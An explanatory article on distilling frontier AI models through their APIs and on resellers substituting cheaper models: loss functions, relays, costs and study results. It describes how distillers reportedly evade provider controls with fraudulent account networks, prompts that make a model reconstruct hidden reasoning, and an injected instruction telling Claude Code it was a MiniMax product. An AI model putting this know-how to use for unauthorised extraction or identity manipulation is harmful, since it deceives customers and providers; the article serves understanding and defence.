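# Distilling frontier AI models through their APIs, and selling cheaper models under their names

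## What are distillation through an API and model substitution?

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distil their own models to make versions that are smaller and cheaper to run. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to another company, which sells the model's answers over the internet and forbids customers to train rival models on them. In model substitution, a seller charges for one named model but answers with another. Both practices are possible because companies that sell access to their best models give customers only text, not the model itself, and cannot track the text after sending it.

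### What a customer buys

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For a given prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". After "My favourite city is", it spreads over many names. Writing x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an answer y, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

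P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The software samples each reply at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same prompt, and two models can give the same answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) characterises a model by P(y | x), its whole probability distribution over replies y to a prompt x, which a single reply can't reveal.

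The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, defines as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed models keep them on their servers and sell answers through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software uses the API to send requests to a model and receive its answers. An endpoint is an address on an API that the seller advertises as serving a particular named model.

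A response from an API typically contains the text of the answer, a label naming the model, and a token count for billing. Whoever sends the response can put any name in the label. Some providers also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered these figures for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered none. The figures are useful for training an imitation, because they provide more information than the words alone, and for checking which model produced a response. After researchers showed that they could use a feature for adjusting token probabilities to reconstruct the full distribution, several large providers removed or restricted the feature.

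Some of the most valuable text a model generates never reaches the customer. Many current models produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer. The trace is ordinary generated text. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, markers separate it from the answer, and a program then sends the two into different streams, as *what is reasoning* explains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about a thing that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while the one with reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

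A rival who could read a model's reasoning would have examples of how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. When OpenAI withheld the raw traces of its o1 model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that the company wanted to stop others from training on them. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Reasoning models*, the raw tokens are still hidden, although customers pay for them. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer cannot read. Anthropic also hides the full reasoning. According to its *Thinking*, the customer receives either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning for the customer's software to send back on the next turn. Anthropic's *Preserved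 thinking*, a notice about changes to its API, explains that the reasoning is encrypted to prevent distillation. Customers of both companies therefore have to trust the provider that much of the text they pay for exists.

### Distillation, with and without permission

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, keeps the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers to similar prompts. DeepSeek did this with its own models, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 and others on reasoning traces from its model R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the reported cost of fine-tuning V3 at about $10,000. That figure excludes pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples. In practice, distillation is a shortcut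 for a developer that already has a competent model or can download one. It cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher.

Distillation differs from stealing the teacher's weights. A thief who copies the weights has the teacher itself and can run it the same day. A distiller trains a student that has its own weights, and perhaps a different size and design, and that resembles the teacher only as far as the training examples capture the teacher's behavior. A thief also has to get into the developer's systems or find help inside the company, whereas a distiller needs only the access that every customer gets.

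Lawmakers have not always distinguished distillation from acquiring a model's weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two members introduced in April, begins with findings that list weights among the things that "model extraction attacks" acquire. But the bill later defines these attacks as extracting a model's capabilities by querying it. Like the bill's definition, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses the term to mean distillation attacks.

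The bill is clearer about permission. It covers extraction that gets round access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs. It excludes training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express authorisation. The bill can therefore cover a paying customer who signs up under their own name, but not a laboratory that distils its own model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. Even NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), an advisory in which the three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of such campaigns, describes distillation as a "legitimate and useful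 technique".

Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher model's provider has forbidden. Providers call it a "distillation attack", but "unauthorised distillation" is the neutral term. Whether distillation is unauthorised depends on the relation between the two companies and can't be determined from the training procedure alone.

### Substitution and its mirror image

Model substitution means answering a request with a different model from the one the seller named and charged for, or with a degraded version of it. The likely substitutes that Cai and colleagues list include a smaller member of the same family, such as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in place of one with 405 billion. They also include a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, and a quantised copy, whose weights the seller has stored at lower precision to save memory. The obvious motive is money,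 though a seller under heavy load may also reroute requests to a less busy variant without telling anyone.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term "model provenance integrity" for the link between the name on an endpoint and the model behind it. The term fits well because the substitute need not be worse. At two of the three unofficial resellers they tested, requests for Gemini-2.0-flash returned answers whose fingerprint matched the newer Gemini-2.5-flash. A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that helps identify a model from its answers, and a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

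A seller can also substitute some of the time. If it answers a fraction ρ of requests with model B and the rest with model A, the customer's answers come from a mixture:

P(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · P_A(y | x) + ρ · P_B(y | x)

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substitution, treats small values of ρ as the case that is hard to detect and the one that matters commercially, because the seller saves money while most answers remain genuine.

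Researchers define honest service differently. For Cai and colleagues, a provider is honest if its answers follow exactly the same distribution as those of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* allows more variation, because an honest seller may run the advertised model differently from the auditor and so get different answers. The second standard seems fairer, but it leaves unclear whether a seller may serve a quantised copy, which runs at lower precision. This saves the seller money but gives a customer who expected the full model a lesser product, so whether it is honest depends on what the seller promised.

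The reverse of substitution is a company presenting another developer's model as its own. The answers may be excellent, but the company takes false credit for them. It doesn't need to train a model, but it does need the other developer's model to run for every request, whereas a distiller can stop buying answers once the student is good enough. The NSA, CISA and FBI report a similar case involving MiniMax, a Chinese developer that used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software work. According to the agencies, MiniMax injected instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. This involved giving the model a false name inside the company, which falls short of selling Claude to the public under a MiniMax label.

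Asking a model its name provides little evidence in either situation. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in an instruction that they were Llama, asking about identity became much less reliable, though some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

### One request through a relay

Relays connect distillation through an API with model substitution. A relay is an unofficial reseller that forwards customers' requests to a provider through its own accounts. In China, people call it a transfer station. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that some relays sell access to Claude for about a tenth of the official price.

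Suppose a programmer pays a relay for model A. She changes one setting so that her software sends its requests to the relay's server instead of the provider's. Her request names model A and carries a credential that the relay issued to her. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how services built this way handle the request. The relay ends the programmer's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. It chooses an account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential, and forwards the request. Both connections are encrypted, but the whole exchange is in plain text on the relay's server.

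If the relay does only this, she gets what she paid for. The relay may also keep a copy of her prompt and the answer, which someone could then use to train a student model. Or it may send her request to a cheaper model B instead of model A and label the reply as A's.

| Party | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of model A | The prompt, its own answer, and the relay's account and network address | Who the programmer is, whether anyone keeps the answer for training, and any request that the relay diverts to model B |
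| Relay | The prompt, the answer, and the inputs and outputs of any tools, all in plain text | Reasoning that the provider withholds or encrypts |
| Customer | The returned text, the model label, the token count and the price | Which model answered, and whether the relay keeps a copy |

The provider's position is worse than the table suggests, because relays mix requests from different customers. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and blended distillation traffic with unrelated requests, so an ordinary programming question and a distiller's prompt could arrive by the same route. As for the customer, Qian writes that any sign of a swap appears on complex tasks, where the output feels off, and that the customer has no clean way to prove it.

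When a relay substitutes model B for model A, its logs contain only B's text, which is useless to a buyer who wants to distil A. The buyer may not be able to tell and, like the programmer, would be paying for model A on a middleman's word. Chinese developers say that some relays harvest and sell their logs, but Qian could not verify how systematic this is or who buys them. Qian also found several collections of purported Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

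A relay could combine both practices by training a student on its customers' exchanges with model A and then selling that student as model A, but neither practice requires the other. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot offers the result as Kimi, not as Claude. A reseller can also substitute a model without distilling one. When Zhang and colleagues requested GPT-5 from two resellers, the fingerprints resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that a reseller can download. Requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner at two resellers returned answers like those of DeepSeek-Chat, the version without reasoning, which DeepSeek sells under that name.

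## How are a model's answers turned into a cheaper imitator?

Distillation through an API grew out of a method for shrinking a company's own models. That method relied on information that most frontier APIs do not provide.

### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their most accurate systems were often groups of networks whose predictions they averaged, and these cost too much to run for large numbers of users. They wanted one small network that behaved like the group.

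They worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier first computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly but keeps their order. Suppose that a network looks at a photograph of a car and gives scores of 4, 2 and 0 to three classes that Hinton and his co-authors use as an illustration (the scores are invented, and the probabilities rounded):

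| Class | Score | Correct label | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The correct label teaches a student only that the picture shows a BMW. The teacher's probabilities also show that a garbage truck would be a more sensible mistake than a carrot, which gives the student some information about how things resemble each other. Raising the temperature makes this information easier to learn. The two wrong classes hold about 13% of the probability at T = 1 and a third at T = 2, so they count for more in training. Real classifiers are often far more confident than this one. A handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Unless the temperature is raised, probabilities this small barely affect the student.

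Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is and that training tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual modern form:

L = α · T² · KL(q⁽ᵀ⁾ ‖ p⁽ᵀ⁾) + (1 − α) · CE(y, p⁽¹⁾)

Here q is the teacher's distribution, p is the student's, y is the correct label, and the superscript gives the temperature. The KL divergence, Σ q · log(q / p), is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. The cross-entropy CE is −log of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to balance imitation against correctness. Raising the temperature shrinks the imitation term's gradients by a factor of about T², so multiplying that term by T² keeps the balance roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy for both terms, which leads to the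 same training because cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 errors, and a small one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to give 3 too low a probability, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the large network's probabilities, which showed which other digits looked a little like a 3.

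### What remains when only text arrives

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so a developer who has the teacher's weights can apply the same loss at each position in a text. An API customer usually can't. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude can get the teacher's text but not its probabilities. Even if an API lists probabilities for the most likely tokens, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that token-by-token matching also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Models from different companies often split the same word into different tokens.

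The replacement comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote the loss for whole answers instead of single words:

L = −Σ_y q(y | x) · log p(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible answer y to the prompt x, which makes it impossible to compute. Kim and Rush therefore searched for one answer that the teacher considered very likely and trained the student on it as if it were the correct translation. They also mention the option that suits an API, which is to draw answers at random from the teacher. Averaged over many draws, the loss on sampled answers equals the full sum. For one sampled answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ it is

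L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where θ stands for the student's weights, on which every p depends. Training averages this over all the examples and leaves the prompt's own tokens out. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on the places where the teacher's choice surprised the student.

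Training a cheaper model on the answers of another model, called the teacher, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which developers also do with answers written by people. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the training target assigns a probability of 1 to the token the teacher chose, instead of using the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) calls training on the full probabilities soft distillation and training on the chosen tokens hard distillation.

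A distiller can recover the missing information, but doing so is expensive. One sample from the classifier in the table would probably be "BMW" and would reveal nothing about trucks or carrots. A thousand samples would contain about 867 BMWs, 117 garbage trucks and 16 carrots, which is the distribution at T = 1. Distillers don't buy a thousand samples of every long answer, but a student trained on answers to many similar prompts learns some of the same pattern. When an API returns only text, the distiller therefore has to buy more of it.

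### From prompts to a trained student

In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues tested the stages of this process one at a time in more than 1,000 experiments. For most experiments, they built a set of 31,600 questions and answers, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. The teachers were open-weight models, but the students learned from text alone, so the findings should largely carry over to teachers behind an API.

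The developer first needs prompts, which can come from forums, competitions and textbooks, or from another model. Students trained on the best and worst sources of coding questions scored 17 points apart. Questions written by a model did as well as human ones, with the top source of each kind in mathematics scoring 58.8 and 58.5. Students trained on the two best coding sources averaged 41.3, while those trained on a more varied mixture of 16 averaged 36.4. Selecting questions that a small model had rated as difficult, or had answered at length, also raised scores by several points.

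Next, the developer samples one or more of the teacher's answers to each question. Guha's team found that sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as using a larger number of questions answered once. A developer who has run short of good questions can therefore sample more answers to the ones they have.

Filtering is meant to remove bad answers. A program can compare a final result with a known solution or run tests on code, and another model can judge the rest. No filter that Guha and colleagues tried gave a significant improvement over keeping everything. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) notes that a teacher can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where guessing works. But in its experiment, students trained on every example with a right final answer did 5–11% better than students trained on examples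 that people had checked for sound reasoning. Strict checking probably hurt because it left fewer examples, and the gain in quality didn't make up for the loss.

Student models learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several of the tests. So a distiller can't assume that the strongest or most expensive model on the market is the best one to copy.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student, either by adjusting all of its weights or by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The amount of data varies widely. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sampled 5,000 reasoning traces and kept 1,900 for training, whereas the final OpenThoughts collection has 1.2 million examples.

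Chen and colleagues describe two weaknesses of plain imitation. First, the student is trained only on good answers, so training never shows which of its own tendencies to correct. Second, the student continues from the teacher's words in training but from its own words in use, so an early mistake can lead to situations that no training example covered. To address this, they record the student's answers before training and pair each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the student's.

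Ishmam and Marino go further with agents that operate a web browser, where one wrong click can spoil everything that follows. Their teacher model reads a student's failed attempt, finds the earliest mistake, and rewrites the reasoning and actions from there. They found that most of the student's training loss came from the teacher's unfamiliar wording and only a few percent from the corrected clicks and commands, so they had the teacher write in the student's style. Here the buyer pays for corrections to a particular student, which a relay's stock of old answers could not provide.

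### Reasoning, grades and tasks

A reasoning trace gives the student the teacher's intermediate steps to imitate as well as its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a teacher could reply only "408", but if it writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student also sees a method that works for other numbers. The loss function stays the same but has many more terms, because the student is also trained on each step. *TraceForge* (2026) follows the idea from Distilling Step-by-Step, which trained small models on a large model's explanations, through Orca to DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used curated reasoning data to teach smaller models.

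Several providers now hide their models' reasoning traces, so distillers look for substitutes. Anthropic reports that prompts it attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but that may not matter much for training. According to Chang and colleagues, answers and short summaries can be expanded into synthetic traces that bring much of the benefit of the originals. *TraceForge* likewise aims to produce traces that are useful to the student, not to reconstruct the teacher's word for word.

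The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a problem, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The student gets feedback on its own attempts, including the bad ones, which an example answer from the teacher doesn't provide. Training on these grades is still distillation, since the grades are outputs of the teacher.

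Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, built such a system with text alone. For each problem the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes a rubric, a list of 4 to 12 criteria with weights. It then judges each student answer against each criterion, without knowing whose answer it is reading. With wₖ as the weight of criterion k, and vₖ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

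r = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. The rubric had five criteria with weights of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3. One student answer factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument. It met four of the criteria and scored 17/22, or 0.77. Another gave a guessed number with an invented derivation. It met only the criterion for stating a final answer and scored 5/22, or 0.23. When a judge gave each answer a single overall score instead, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55, so the rubric separated the partly correct answer from the bluff much more sharply.

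In a matched comparison on four mathematics contests, fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised a small student's average by 1.7 percentage points, while rubric rewards raised it by 30.2. In a related test on one contest, rubrics that the teacher wrote from the problem alone raised the student's score from 24.2% to 60.8%, and the full method reached 65.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from practising under a competent grader rather than from knowledge copied from the teacher's answers. Mathematics answers are also easy to verify, and Hong and colleagues leave more open-ended tasks for later research.

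A third service is writing the tasks themselves. Anthropic says that some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. The student can attempt a task many times, whereas an answer shows it only one solution to one problem. If the task comes with a test, such as a program that checks whether code works, the student can keep practising with no further help from the teacher. Because its reward then depends on the test, it can in principle find solutions that the teacher would have missed. The main weakness is that a careless test will reward wrong solutions.

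### From prediction APIs to Alpaca

Researchers were copying models through APIs years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, under the name of model extraction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that let customers train a simple model and charge others for its predictions. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p. The conversion is easy to reverse:

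log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

Each query therefore yields one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for the whole model (eleven for a model with ten inputs). The team trained models in their own accounts and then extracted them. One model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds to extract, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. When they used only the predicted class, without probabilities, extraction needed up to 100 times as many queries. Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a modern language model this way, so its imitators are approximations.

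*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) applied model extraction to language models. Google had publicly released BERT, a pretrained language model that companies could fine-tune for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned their own copy of BERT on a service's predictions, and their queries did not have to make sense. Using 67,349 strings of random words, at an estimated cost of $62, they built a review classifier that was 90.1% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the original. With queries drawn from Wikipedia text, the copy reached 91.4%, and it lost only a tenth of a point when the service returned labels without probabilities. They concluded that hiding probabilities would not stop extraction. However, their classification tasks had only two or three possible labels, so a label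 alone left out much less information than a single sampled token does.

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to general-purpose assistants. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, showed some of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning then took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. OpenAI's terms already prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, one reason the team gave for restricting Alpaca to academic research.

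### What the answers cost

Reasoning traces are much longer than Alpaca's answers, but the arithmetic is just as simple. Suppose a distiller buys 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens:

100,000 × 5,000 = 500 million tokens, and 500 × $10 = $5,000

At the same length and price, a collection the size of OpenThoughts would cost $60,000.

The real bill for answers would be higher, because providers also charge for prompts and some of the purchased text will be useless. If the distiller kept 1,900 of every 5,000 answers, as in the Meta study, 100,000 usable ones would cost about $13,000. Customers also pay for hidden reasoning, which can add more. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were hidden. At that ratio, 100,000 answers with 5,000 visible tokens each would cost about $36,600, although one short response is a poor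 guide to long ones. Grading costs money too. With eight student answers and up to 12 criteria, the system that Hong's team built can require 96 verdicts on a single problem, and the teacher has to read the student's work to reach them.

None of these figures includes the cost of the computers that train the student, the engineers who choose the prompts and test the results, or the failed attempts. The largest cost left out is the student's pretraining. Alpaca's $600 paid for turning LLaMA 7B, which Meta had already trained, into a model that follows instructions. Taori and colleagues say they needed two things, a strong pretrained model and good instruction data, and the API supplied only the data. For a distiller that has to pretrain its own student, a few thousand dollars' worth of answers is a small part of the budget.

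## How much of the original's ability does the imitator gain?

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". Experiments bear this out for some skills and contradict it for others. One way to compare them is to ask what share of the gap between student and teacher the training closed:

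share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student model's score rises from 20 to 25 and its teacher scores 30, the student has closed half the gap. The share of the gap closed is negative if training made the student worse. It is only a rough guide for comparing results across different tests, because the last few points are often the hardest to gain.

### Style without knowledge

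In early 2023 several groups followed Alpaca with imitators of ChatGPT, and some claimed that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of them. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

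On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes lowered the scores. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the score of a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding data.

The crowd workers had mostly been rewarding style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, asked again, repeated the list 83% of the time. In one example, about reinforcement learning, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and then a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its content was wrong.

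Style probably transfers easily because every training example contains it, whereas a particular fact may appear once or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues add that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses roughly a thousand times more data than their imitation sets. Fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. It can also teach the model to guess if the teacher's answers rely on knowledge that the student lacks.

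What the prompts covered made a large difference. When the team trained the same LLaMA model instead on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble Natural Questions, its score on that test rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap with ChatGPT. Some of that gain may reflect practice at giving short answers in the test's format. Still, copying one narrow skill was far easier than copying ChatGPT in general.

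### What reasoning traces changed

Those imitators learned from finished answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, many with long reasoning traces. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct first attempts on AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest for strong school students), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

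| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distilled from R1 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
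| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The largest distilled student came within ten points of its teacher on all three tests and beat the model that had learned by reinforcement learning alone. The smallest student shows how uneven the transfer can be. It scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI that scored 9.3, but on the science questions it scored only 33.8 to GPT-4o's 49.9. The choice of base model mattered too. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with fewer than half as many.

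Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used very little data compared with DeepSeek. They collected 59,000 questions, bought reasoning traces and answers from a Gemini model through Google's API, and picked 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The Gemini model solved 18. Fine-tuning alone therefore closed 70% of the gap between the original Qwen model and Gemini, though the test is so short that solving one problem more or fewer after training would change that figure by ten percentage points.

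A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and a grading model marked only 53.6% of these solutions correct. The student most likely learned the mathematics in pretraining and learned from the traces to work at length and check its work. The examples had to be chosen carefully. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored well above this one, but it also had a stronger teacher.

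### Practice after imitation

DeepSeek left out reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of distillation, and noted that adding it could raise scores substantially. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, in tests on small models and mathematics problems.

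The reason has to do with problems that a model solves only occasionally. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning needs such successes, because without any it has nothing to reinforce. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) more than reinforcement learning did when k was large, even where it improved first-attempt accuracy less. A distilled student can therefore do poorly on first attempts and still be a good starting point for further training.

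In nearly all of their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone also beat distillation alone, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. This may be because most of their students learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a much weaker teacher than R1.

The same study suggests how much a student loses when the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning. The researchers had a weak model expand such summaries into full-length reasoning and trained a student on the result. In a trial with an open-weight teacher, this student did worse than one trained on the teacher's real reasoning, but after both went through reinforcement learning, they scored essentially the same on the harder tests. Trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini also ended with similar scores. The students that went through both reasoning training and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result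 may not hold for the far larger models that commercial rivals train.

Without that later practice, the form of the data matters a lot. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini, which cost them $173. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. It scored 27.6% after training on the answers alone, and 1.6% after training on the answers with their summaries. When another model first rebuilt plausible reasoning from the same material for it to train on, it scored 43.7%.

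That last figure overstates how much GPT-5.4 mini contributed. The model that rebuilt the reasoning was trained on R1's traces, and a student trained directly on those traces also scored 43.7%. When a much weaker model replaced R1, the student scored 31.6% after training on the rebuilt reasoning, but fell to 19.7% after training on the weaker model's own traces. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs clearly helped in this second comparison, but the student gained only 3.3 points over its score before training. On LiveCodeBench, neither version improved on the untrained student.

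### Agents that must act on their own results

Unlike a model answering a contest problem, a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a program over dozens of steps, and each step changes what it sees next. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *Open-SWE-Traces*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, recorded 207,489 runs in which two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, worked on real software issues, then fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters on those runs. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures the share of real bugs an agent fixes, the student rose from 51.6% to 61.7%. That closed about a third of the gap to MiniMax-M2.5, which scored 80.2%, and about half of the gap to Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 72.0%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the student rose from 28.4% to 36.8%, closing about a third of the gap.

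These shares are smaller than the one for s1, and one likely reason is that the tasks are long. If a student makes an unrecoverable mistake with probability p at each of n steps, its chance of finishing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance is 90% for a 10-step task and 37% for a 100-step task. The teachers' runs averaged between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the set-up. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but plain imitation gives them little practice at recovering. In one of the two test set-ups, the NVIDIA student got stuck in loops in 5–10% of cases and ran out of turns.

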